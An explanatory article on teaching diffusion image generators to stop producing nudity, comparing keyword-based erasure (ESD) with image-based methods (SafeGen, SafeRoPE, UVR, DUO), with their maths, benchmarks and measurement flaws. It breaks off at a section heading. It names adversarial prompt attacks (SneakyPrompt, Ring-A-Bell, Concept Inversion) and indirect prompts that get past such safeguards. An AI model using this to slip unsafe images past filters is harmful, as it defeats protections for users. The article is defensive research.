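# Teaching image generators what is unsafe from images rather than prompt wording

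## How text-to-image models take in unsafe concepts, and why wording is a weak handle on them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, gore and other material that most developers don't want their products to reproduce. Much of the research on this problem uses Stable Diffusion, a model whose code and weights anyone can download. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's training set had more than 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs, and that its developers kept the images that the collection's curators had marked as possibly inappropriate.

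Training a model on filtered data takes a lot of compute and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered out explicit images. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes far less compute, but anyone who runs an open model can remove the filter. Researchers have therefore turned to concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, which changes the trained model or the way it samples to stop it from producing a chosen kind of content.

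Someone has to specify the unsafe concept, meaning the kind of image content (such as nudity or gore) that the model should not produce. A keyword-defined method does this with words or prompts, while a visually defined method uses images or a classifier trained on images. This choice matters so much because of how a prompt enters the generator.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A latent is a compressed numerical form of an image. An encoder shrinks the image's height and width by a fixed factor, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels with little visible loss. The generator works only on latents, which saves a lot of computation.

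Training starts from a captioned image. The encoder turns the image into a latent, and the training program mixes in random noise ε, more of it at a higher time step t. A network (here a U-Net, a common design for image processing) receives the noisy latent z_t, the caption c and the step t, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

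This loss does not distinguish nudes from landscapes, so the network learns to generate both in the same way and associates each with whatever captions accompanied such pictures online.

To make a new image, the model runs the process backwards. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and the sampler draws a latent of pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler subtracts a portion of it. This takes from a few dozen to a thousand steps. The decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels.

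On its own this procedure follows prompts rather loosely. The standard fix comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they delete the caption at random from some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, ε_prompt with the prompt and ε_blank without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

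$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}}\,]$$

With α = 1, this is the prompted prediction. Stable Diffusion users typically set α to about 7.5, which gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less. (Ho and Salimans write the weight as w = α − 1, so weights from different papers may not be directly comparable.) The bracketed term is a direction in latent space, roughly toward what the prompt describes. If the network's predictions were exact, it would follow the gradient of an implicit classifier that scores how well the latent fits c. Ho and Salimans warn that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any classifier. Still, the direction works well in practice, and a good deal of safety work relies on reversing its sign to push the image away from c.

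The prompt vectors reach the picture through particular layers. In a cross-attention layer, the network computes queries Q from the current image representation, and keys K and values V from the prompt vectors, and combines them as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of the vectors. Each spot in the image thereby picks up information from the words most relevant to it. A self-attention layer uses the same formula but computes Q, K and V all from the image, so that parts of the picture influence one another: an arm lines up with a shoulder. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeGen*, call the first kind text-dependent and the second vision-only.

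Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the difference with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was present, while the self-attention layers contributed to it in both pictures. The separation is imperfect because by the later steps the image representation already carries the effects of the prompt. Still, some of the layers a model uses to draw an object evidently contribute whether or not the prompt names it.

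### Erasing a word

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in the same paper, is an example of a keyword-defined method. It needs only one word, such as "nudity", and the model itself, so it has the advantage that nobody has to collect explicit images.

ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ\*, and trains a second copy. The second copy produces half-finished latents for the prompt "nudity". For each of them the frozen copy predicts the noise twice, with the word (ε_word) and without it (ε_blank), and ESD trains the second copy towards this target:

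$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{word}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}}\,]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. If η were zero, the target would be the unprompted prediction, and the model would treat "nudity" as if nobody had asked for it. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, describe the usual objective of keyword erasure in nearly those terms: the output for the erased word should match the output for a neutral prompt such as "a photo". ESD goes further. At η = 1 the target lies as far from the unprompted prediction as the original model's answer to "nudity" did, on the opposite side. In terms of probabilities, the edited model should make an image x less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the word:

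$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

A thousand training steps, each on a single sample, were enough to cut the number of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, or by 83%, at η = 1. Higher settings removed more (88% at η = 3 and 92% at η = 10), but they also reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary object classes by 14% and 34%, compared with 7% at η = 1.

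ESD's effect depends heavily on which weights it retrains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which works well for an artist's style. Van Gogh's style disappears when the prompt names him, and other painters' styles remain mostly intact. ESD-u changes all the weights except cross-attention and is recommended for nudity, where the goal is to remove the content even when the prompt never mentions it. For sexual prompts, the original model's images had a 0.35 probability of being classed as inappropriate. When both variants erased the same word at η = 3, ESD-x reduced that probability to 0.23 and ESD-u to 0.12.

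### Other ways to ask

ESD can weaken a concept beyond the exact wording used to erase it. Gandikota and colleagues tried erasing the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using five paraphrases, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", instead of its name, and then prompted the model with the name. The original model drew the tower in 79 images out of 100. After erasure, the average was 38. The text encoder gives related phrases related vectors, so erasing one weakens the others. But cutting the rate by about half is a poor result for a safeguard, and this test used descriptions that plainly refer to one building.

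Nudity has no well-defined set of descriptions. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, observe that removing "nudity" from a model may leave "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" intact. Li and colleagues point to the names of adult film actors and words with both an innocent and a sexual meaning. No list of sex-related words covers these, because their sexual meaning comes from the pictures they accompanied in the training data.

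A prompt can produce nudity even when the user doesn't intend it and none of its words is a plausible candidate for a blocklist. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "[country] body" for fifty countries and generated a hundred images for each. On average, 35% of the images were nudes, but for Japan over 75% were. Of the hundred training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the fifty countries.

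Describing a concept more fully helps to erase it, but indirect prompts can still bring it back. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a keyword is only a "narrow point estimate" of a concept, and they train existing erasure methods on about twenty varied prompts instead of one. This considerably improves nudity erasure for several of those methods. They also tested Nintendo's Mario, which is a copyright problem rather than a safety one. They erased the character from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the method of Bui and colleagues, and had a vision-language model rate how much the resulting images resembled him, from 0 to 100. With the original method, the score was 12.70 on their general benchmark and 38.13 on prompts that describe Mario without naming him. Training on varied prompts lowered the second score only to 33.75.

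People can think of all these prompts without any special effort. An adversarial prompt is one that a person or a computer has chosen to draw out unsafe content despite a safeguard. Park and colleagues describe two attacks, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, that search for prompts whose vectors resemble those of known unsafe prompts. The resulting text may look like gibberish or something harmless, and it doesn't need to contain any word that the safeguard's designers thought of.

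*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two things an erasure method might do. It might make the model less likely to produce the concept at all, or it might only interfere with the model's internal guidance, so that the familiar words no longer lead to the picture but the model can still draw it. In the second case, any route to the concept that the training did not cover will still work. Experiments must go beyond counting nudes on ordinary prompts to determine which of the two a method does, because both can produce a low count.

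Erasing a keyword also removes too much. Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then generated 200 images for each of a range of other concepts. The model became noticeably worse at "women", "men" and "person", but hardly changed on "a photo" and "bamboo". This loss of harmless content that resembles the erased concept is called over-erasure. The word "nudity" therefore covers too few of the prompts that lead to nudity, and erasing it also removes part of the model's ability to generate clothed people.

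### Defining the concept by what it looks like

The alternative is to define unsafe concepts using images. A nude image shows a naked body however the user phrases the request, so a visual definition should not depend on the wording. Researchers have tried this in three main ways.

The most direct way to define an unsafe concept visually is to supply example images of it. SafeGen retrains the image-only layers on explicit pictures, and Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), the method of Park and colleagues, trains on matched unsafe and safe versions of a picture. The matching is useful because a single image is ambiguous. A photograph of a naked woman in a forest also shows a woman and a forest, and the image alone does not indicate which of these the model should unlearn.

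A classifier can also define what is unsafe. It learns from labelled examples to score an image or a latent as safe or unsafe, and its score can then trigger a block or steer the sampling. Steering with a classifier predates the guidance formula above. Ho and Salimans wanted to avoid it partly because the classifier has to be trained on noisy data. Steering requires scores while the image is still mostly noise, and off-the-shelf classifiers are trained only on clean images.

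The remaining form marks out the region of an embedding space where unsafe examples cluster and treats anything that lands inside it as unsafe. CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, also has an image encoder, and the two place related items, whether pictures or phrases, close together in a shared space. The search for images near "japanese body" used this space.

Where a method gets its definition of unsafe content is separate from where it intervenes in the model. ESD-u takes its definition from a word but acts on layers that do not receive the prompt. Conversely, Concept Inversion, an attack that Park and colleagues use in their tests, learns from unsafe images and stores the result as a new text vector, which the attacker then puts into a prompt. A safeguard could likewise take its definition from photographs and act on prompt vectors, but it might still miss a prompt whose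 vectors lie somewhere unexpected.

A method that learns from images can also depend on text for its examples. DUO generates its unsafe images by prompting the model with a word like "naked", although training never uses the prompt to identify what to forget. For any method described as independent of text, it matters both where the examples came from and which part of the generator the method changes.

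### The measuring tools

Almost every result in this field comes from a handful of automatic measures, each with a blind spot.

The usual test set is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues extracted from those written by real users. Its categories include hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. I2P is a decent test of indirect wording because many of the prompts look harmless. But nobody wrote them to defeat an erased model, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks. Most of the prompts also don't lead to nudity. The 796 images showing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are 17% of the total.

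NudeNet is a detector that finds body parts in an image and labels them as covered or exposed. It does not detect violence or anything else outside its classes, and Gandikota and colleagues found so many false alarms for male genitalia that they had to check by hand. Counts also depend on the set-up. Using the same base model, prompts and detector as the ESD paper, Pham and colleagues report that ESD reduced exposed body parts from 743 to 377, a fall of about half, while the ESD paper reports a fall of 83%. One team added up body-part detections and the other reported images, and the two may have retrained different layers. Because of such differences, percentages from different papers should not be ranked together.

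Q16 is a broader classifier that flags an image as inappropriate if it fits any of several categories, including violence and self-harm. It errs on the side of flagging and does not indicate which category applied. Researchers often combine it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either classifier flags it. The probabilities of 0.35, 0.23 and 0.12 above come from that combination, so they do not measure nudity alone.

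The defense success rate is the share of test prompts for which a detector finds no unsafe content in the output. Any errors the detector makes therefore affect the rate. A grey smear also counts as a success because it contains no nudity, so the rate means little without a measure of image quality.

To measure image quality, most papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between a large set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. The real images usually come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. On 30,000 COCO prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.50, while ESD-u, which had nudity erased, scored slightly better at 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the lack of nudity in COCO may be the reason. Scores for the same method can also vary. For the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers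 away from a list of unsafe words during sampling, the published FID was 18.76, but Gandikota's team got 25.29 when they ran it themselves.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. It hardly differs between models in these experiments, at 0.1592 for the original model and 0.1585 for ESD-u. (Some papers use a scale on which similar models score around 31.) Real COCO photographs scored 0.1561, lower than both models, so small differences mean little. FID and the CLIP score are also averaged over thousands of everyday scenes, which can hide the damage to "women" and "person". Bui and colleagues found that damage with the CLIP score only because they computed it separately for each concept.

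LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look, with higher numbers meaning a greater difference. Researchers use it to compare images generated from the same prompt and starting noise before and after erasure. Park and colleagues report 1 − LPIPS, so that higher means better preservation. This score drops even when a change does no harm, such as when the edited model returns a different but equally good picture of a woman reading.

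## Retraining the image-only layers on unsafe examples

Li and colleagues' method, SafeGen, retrains Stable Diffusion on explicit photographs with a blank prompt, changing only the self-attention layers. Stable Diffusion originally learned from captioned images, but its classifier-free guidance relies partly on a noise prediction made without the prompt. Training that prediction doesn't require captions, so SafeGen can use images alone.

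In a preliminary test, altering the blank-prompt prediction while keeping the prompt's vectors the same made the pictures hard to interpret, and they no longer resembled what the prompt described. This prediction clearly has a large effect on the result.

The U-Net also has convolutional layers that don't take in the prompt, but each combines information from only a small neighbourhood of the image. Self-attention relates every location to every other, which should help the network respond to a naked body whatever its size or position. Li and colleagues report that retraining self-attention alone worked better than retraining all the text-independent layers with the same settings.

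### A hundred triplets and two losses

SafeGen's training set has only 100 triplets of images. Each contains a pornographic photograph, a copy with the nudity under a thick mosaic, and an unrelated everyday photograph of people. A ready-made neural network adds the mosaic, with blocks one twenty-fifth of the image's width and height. The everyday photographs are included to make the model less likely to erase clothed people. Five random selections of explicit and everyday pictures gave almost the same removal rate, so the choice of pictures matters little.

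The encoder turns the three images into latents: zⁿ (nude), zᵐ (mosaic) and zᵇ (benign). The training program then adds noise to them, using identical noise for the nude image and its mosaic copy. The loss has one term for unsafe images and one for harmless images:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_{U^*}(z^n_t, t) - \Big(z^n_T - z^m_T + \sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon^n_t\Big)\right\|_2^2$$

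$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_{U^*}(z^b_t, t) - \epsilon^b_t\right\|_2^2$$

$$\min_{W^*}\;\left(0.1\,\mathcal{L}_m + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_p\right)$$

Here ε_U\* is the noise that the edited U-Net predicts, T is the noisiest step, and W\* stands for the weights that produce the queries, keys and values in self-attention. All other weights stay frozen.

The preservation term, L_p, is the ordinary training loss applied to the everyday photographs. The mosaic term, L_m, trains the network to predict the added noise plus the difference between the noisy nude latent and the noisy mosaic latent. Both latents received the same noise, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the original images. The network therefore learns to treat whatever distinguishes a naked body from its mosaic version as noise. When the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, the body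 should disappear and the mosaic should remain.

(The printed formula is loose. It compares the prediction at a single step with the noise summed over all steps, while the derivation in the paper's appendix compares one total with the other. It also leaves out the scaling factors of a real noise schedule.)

Training takes 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues also tried giving the mosaic term more weight, up to an even split with harmless images. Removal rates on adversarial prompts varied between 93.7% and 99.0% with no steady trend, but the CLIP score on harmless prompts fell from 24.60 to 23.87. The researchers could therefore give harmless images 90% of the weight without an obvious loss of safety.

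### What the 99.4% counts

Li and colleagues applied SafeGen to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on three kinds of prompts meant to produce sexual images. They took 931 sexual prompts from I2P and made 400 with the SneakyPrompt attack, some containing natural words and others invented ones. The largest set, NSFW-56k, has 56,000 captions that BLIP-2, a captioning model, wrote for pornographic images.

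Their main measure is the nudity removal rate, the percentage by which a defence reduces the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet finds, compared with the unprotected model.

| Defence | SneakyPrompt, natural words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% |
| ESD | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
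| Filter on finished images | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 66.4% |

The 99.4% in the paper's abstract comes from NSFW-56k, where NudeNet found 4,533 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 27 in SafeGen's. The percentage is therefore a reduction in detected body parts, including bellies and male chests, rather than in unsafe prompts or images. The original model's total is also surprisingly small. If each prompt produced one image, it is about one exposed body part for every twelve pornographic captions. Either the team generated images for only some of the captions, or most captions did not lead to nudity that NudeNet could detect. Either way, the result rests on far fewer unsafe images than the name NSFW-56k suggests.

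The "eight baselines" include only four rival defences, because one is the unprotected model and four are settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. Li and colleagues describe ESD as retraining the cross-attention layers, which is the ESD-x variant, but Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity. If Li's team ran ESD-x, the table understates how well keyword erasure can work.

SafeGen's own results vary too. On SneakyPrompt's natural-word prompts, its removal rate is 98.2% in the main table but 92.8% in a later experiment with 200 prompts and three images per prompt. In that experiment, SafeGen reached 98.2% only when combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, though the match with the main table may be a coincidence. In another team's tests, reported in *SafeGuider* (2025), SafeGen's removal rate ranged from 59% to 92%, depending on the prompts.

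Harmless images changed little on average. With 25,000 COCO captions, FID rose from 20.05 to 20.31 and the CLIP score fell from 24.56 to 24.33. Li and colleagues also showed pictures to 82 adults, who judged that SafeGen had wrongly censored fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 harmless images.

### How far SafeGen is independent of text

Li and colleagues call SafeGen "text-agnostic", which accurately describes its training, since it uses no unsafe words. But the user's prompt still steers generation, and the paper only partly explains why SafeGen works despite this.

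According to that account, SafeGen makes the blank-prompt prediction safe and does not interfere with the prompted one. The guidance formula shows why this can't be enough. With the usual guidance weight of 7.5, it becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = 7.5\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - 6.5\,\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$$

The blank prediction has a negative weight in the total. Suppose SafeGen adds a correction δ to the predicted noise, so that subtracting the noise replaces nudity with mosaic. If only the blank prediction contained δ, the total would contain −6.5δ, and the sampler would push the image towards nudity. SafeGen can work because the network uses the same self-attention layers for the prompted and blank predictions. If both contain δ in full, the total contains 7.5δ − 6.5δ = δ, the intended correction.

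The protection therefore depends on whether what the network learned with a blank prompt carries over to prompted predictions. During those predictions, the unchanged cross-attention layers keep adding information from the user's words, and neither loss term trains the network to correct the image under those conditions. In this simplified arithmetic, the total would have the wrong sign if the prompted prediction contained less than about 87% of δ.

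The SafeGen paper's own results are encouraging evidence that the correction carries over. SafeGen's removal rates range from 92.7% to 99.4% across the four columns of the table, while ESD's range from 63.9% to 85.3%. Wording evidently affected SafeGen less on these prompts, but this may not hold for every possible prompt.

### The cost of a ruined picture

A mosaic is a convenient training target because software can produce it without anyone deciding what a safe version of each photograph should look like. But it teaches the model to produce a damaged picture for an unsafe request. On NSFW-56k, the average CLIP score fell from 26.61 to 17.16, so the images lost much more of the prompt's content than just the nudity.

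Li and colleagues treat a low CLIP score on these prompts as a success. This is reasonable when someone is trying to make pornography, but less so for the many I2P prompts that look harmless, or for a user who types "japanese body" and doesn't want a nude. In those cases, a useful response would be a picture of a clothed person.

The damage also seems to extend well beyond the areas that the training mosaics covered. In one part of the user study, participants still considered 45.83% of images sexually explicit when the same mosaic tool had covered the nudity after generation, compared with 0.07% of SafeGen's images. The retrained model probably hides far more of the scene, which makes it safer but less useful. *PromptSafe* (2025), which presents a competing method, criticises SafeGen for "semantically void or vague outputs", and Park and colleagues also object to blurred targets.

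SafeGen can also censor non-sexual nudity, such as sculptures. Li and colleagues report that adding nude sculptures and men in beach shorts to the harmless training images reduces this problem. The choice of harmless examples therefore partly determines what the model censors. Li and colleagues also suggest combining SafeGen with ESD or Safe Latent Diffusion, which tend to put clothes on exposed bodies.

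It is also unclear whether SafeGen removes the model's knowledge of nudity, as the paper claims. The loss only trains the network to turn naked bodies into mosaics, and to do that, the network has to respond to naked bodies differently from everything else.

### When text and image share attention layers

SafeGen needs layers that the prompt doesn't enter directly. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer, which has no such layers. It represents each patch of the image and each piece of the prompt as a vector called a token, puts all the tokens in one sequence, and applies attention to the whole sequence:

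$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{image}}]\,[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{text}};V_{\text{image}}]$$

Each patch thus receives information from the text tokens and the other patches in a single operation, and the text tokens receive information from the image.

*SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of block in FLUX.1. Some blocks compute queries, keys and values with separate weights for text and image tokens, so developers could still retrain only the image weights. But those weights also affect how the image tokens respond to the prompt. Other blocks use the same weights for both, so any change to them alters how the model processes text. FLUX.1 also has more than 10 billion parameters, which makes retraining it expensive.

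SafeRoPE therefore leaves the original weights alone and adds small rotations inside the attention layers. A multimodal transformer has over 1,000 attention heads, units that each carry out their own attention calculation. For each head, the team collected the query and key vectors that unsafe phrases such as "nude girl" produce, and found a few directions, the columns of a matrix U, that capture most of their variation. A new vector q then receives a risk score between 0 and 1, the fraction of its squared length that lies along those directions:

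$$\text{LRS}(q) = \frac{\|UU^\top q\|^2}{\|q\|^2}$$

SafeRoPE acts only on heads where high scores are much more common for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. It rotates only the part of the vector that lies along the unsafe directions, and rotates it more strongly when the score is higher. The rotations are trained to change the model's predictions as much as possible on unsafe prompts and as little as possible on COCO images.

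On FLUX.1-dev, SafeRoPE reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 10.3% to 7.0% on 854 sexual I2P prompts, and from 38.8% to 15.4% on Unsafe-1K, a set of prompts that Yang and colleagues wrote to get past safeguards. The Unsafe-1K result is weaker evidence because the training prompts also came from that set. Yang and colleagues found that text and image tokens need different treatment even though they share attention, since a single rotation for both left 24.2% of Unsafe-1K images unsafe. But SafeRoPE still defines nudity by words in prompts, so it does not solve the problem SafeGen addresses.

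The same lead authors use the same visual definition of unsafe content in a second method, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR). In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) first measured which tokens attend to which in FLUX.1-dev, averaging over ten prompts. Attention from text to image was prominent in the first three sampling steps, after which attention among image patches dominated. They conclude that the prompt introduces unsafe content early and that the image patches then amplify it. Ten prompts are a small sample, and attention scores alone don't establish causation, but the pattern suggests a short period in which to intervene.

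UVR needs just two unsafe example images, which the team generates by prompting the model. Segmentation software marks the exposed skin, and UVR stores the attention outputs for those patches as a set of anchors, A. While making a new image, it compares each patch's output O with the anchors and flags the patch if

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{o\in A}\frac{O\cdot o}{\sqrt{D}} \ge \tau$$

where D is the length of the vectors and τ is a threshold. In the early steps, UVR mixes random noise into the flagged patches. It also weakens their attention to the prompt and strengthens their attention to unflagged patches. The later steps can then fill the gap with something that suits the rest of the picture, so the model doesn't have to learn a mosaic as the right answer.

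UVR reduced the number of unsafe images from 207 to 40 on the 854 I2P prompts, and from 449 to 97 on 1,039 Unsafe-1K prompts. The paper claims a 91% "erase rate" for image generation, which appears to be the share of Unsafe-1K prompts that produced no detected nudity. For the unprotected model, that share was already 57%. SafeGen instead measures the reduction in unsafe output, which for UVR is about 78%, although this figure counts images and SafeGen's counts body parts. Most of UVR's effect comes from the noise, since 39.4% of the images were still unsafe without it, compared with 43.2% for the unprotected model.

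UVR also helps when the unsafe content comes from a picture rather than a prompt. Yang and colleagues gave FLUX.1-Kontext, an image-editing model, unsafe pictures to edit. On pictures made from Unsafe-1K prompts, the unprotected model returned 402 unsafe images. EraseAnything, a text-based erasure method designed for FLUX, only reduced the number to 400. UVR reduced it to 151, which still leaves many unsafe edits.

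Neither paper compares its method with SafeGen, so it is unclear how much protection SafeGen's training would give in a model with shared attention. UVR's results are also weaker for concepts other than nudity. On sets of 99 prompts, the share of images in which a CLIP-based test detected the concept fell from 68% to 33.3% for blood and from 72% to 40% for weapons. Yang and colleagues recommend UVR for content that is unacceptable in almost any context, and advise adding human oversight or context-aware moderation for medical, artistic and journalistic images.

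## Preference training on matched unsafe and safe images

SafeGen teaches a model to replace nudity with a mosaic, so an unsafe request produces a ruined picture. Park and colleagues designed DUO to produce a more useful one. They pair each unsafe image with a safe version of the same scene and train the model to favour the safe version.

### Why one unsafe image is ambiguous

Ordinary training reduces the error in a network's noise predictions for an image. The simplest way to make the network unlearn the image is to increase that error until the network can no longer generate it.

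Training the network to increase its error on a picture of a naked woman in a forest doesn't single out the nudity. The error is a single number for the whole latent, so the network can increase it by getting worse at skin, trees, faces or photographic texture, and the loss doesn't favour any of these over the others. The error can also keep growing, so training has no natural stopping point.

Pairing a picture of a naked woman in a forest with one of the same woman clothed in the same forest makes the task much clearer. If the network gets worse at generating trees, its error rises by about the same amount on both pictures. To raise the error on the first picture relative to the second, it has to change how it handles whatever differs between them. The more closely the pictures match, the more precisely they define the unsafe concept.

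### Making the pairs

Park and colleagues found that changing "naked" to "dressed" in the prompt and generating the picture again often changed unrelated features too, which brings the ambiguity back. They instead make the safe picture with SDEdit, an editing technique that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2021.

The model first generates an image from the prompt "naked". The program then adds noise up to 75% of the way through the noise schedule, which destroys the details but leaves traces of the overall layout. The model then removes the noise with guidance towards "dressed" and away from "naked". The result has a similar composition, but the person is clothed. If NudeNet finds no nudity in the unsafe image, or finds some in the safe one, the program generates that image again.

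Park and colleagues made 256 image pairs for nudity. When they varied the number of pairs from 1 to 1,024, results improved up to about 64 and hardly changed after that. Like SafeGen, DUO needs very few images, but it doesn't require anyone to collect pornographic photographs.

The pairs have two weaknesses. All the unsafe images come from the one-word prompt "naked", so they show only what Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates for that word. And NudeNet both selects the training pairs and scores the finished model, so any kind of nudity it tends to miss may be absent from the training set and uncounted in the results.

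### From preferences to denoising errors

DUO trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed to train language models on people's choices between two answers. In DUO, the safe image is always the preferred one, so nobody has to choose between the two.

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise choices. Each image x has a reward r(x), and the probability that the safe image x⁺ beats the unsafe image x⁻ depends on the difference between their rewards:

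$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A model that pursued nothing but reward could drift a long way from the original and forget how to draw ordinary pictures, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta^*}\big)$$

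Here θ\* stands for the original weights, and D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of images has moved from the old one. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the original probability of each image by exp(r(x)/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

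In other words, an image's reward corresponds to how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. DPO therefore doesn't need a separate network to estimate rewards. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. The constant Z is the same for both images, so it cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\theta^*}(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\theta^*}(x^-)}\right)$$

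A diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of a picture the way a language model can for an answer, because many different sequences of half-finished latents can lead to the same picture, and its probability is the total over all of them. Wallace and colleagues addressed this with Diffusion-DPO, which compares whole sequences instead of finished images. It replaces the model's own denoising sequences with ones made by adding noise to the training images, which takes much less computation. It also moves the averaging over sequences outside the logarithm. Since −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the new loss is at least as large as the original, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original loss.

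After these steps, each log-probability ratio becomes a difference in how well the two networks predict noise. Let Δ be the change in squared error on an image since training began:

$$\Delta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\|^2$$

A lower error corresponds to a higher probability, which introduces a minus sign:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta^+ - \Delta^-]\big)$$

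(The full formula also multiplies β by the number of time steps and a weight for the noise level. DUO's main formula leaves both out, so its values of β may not be comparable with those in other papers. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also uses separate noise for the two images, whereas Park and colleagues write the same symbol for both.)

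The DUO paper prints this loss with a plus sign before the original model's error in the bracket for the unsafe image, where there should be a minus. The signs above match the version of Diffusion-DPO that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use for safety training in *AlignGuard*. *Linear-DPO* (2026), which repeats the derivation, also arrives at a negative sign in front of β. With the formula as printed, β = 500 and an original error of just 0.01, the loss would be almost zero before training began, and the model would learn next to nothing. DUO clearly does learn, so this is probably a typing error.

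A single step with made-up numbers shows how the loss behaves. At the start, the trained model is identical to the original, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training with β = 500 the error has fallen by 0.001 on the safe image and risen by 0.002 on the unsafe one. Then

$$-500\,[-0.001 - 0.002] = 1.5, \qquad -\log\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$$

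The strength of the next update is proportional to 1 − σ(1.5), or about 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start. Updates therefore weaken as the model gets better at distinguishing the two images, unlike in backwards training on a single image.

With β = 100, the same changes in error give a margin of only 0.3 and a loss of about 0.55, and the push is still at 0.43. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original before the push weakens, which removes more of the unsafe concept but risks more damage to everything else the model can generate. As β approaches zero, DUO reduces to raising the error on unsafe images and lowering it on safe ones, and Park and colleagues found that the images then degrade. They also lower the learning rate in proportion as they raise β, because a larger β would otherwise make the first training steps larger.

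### Keeping the rest of the model intact

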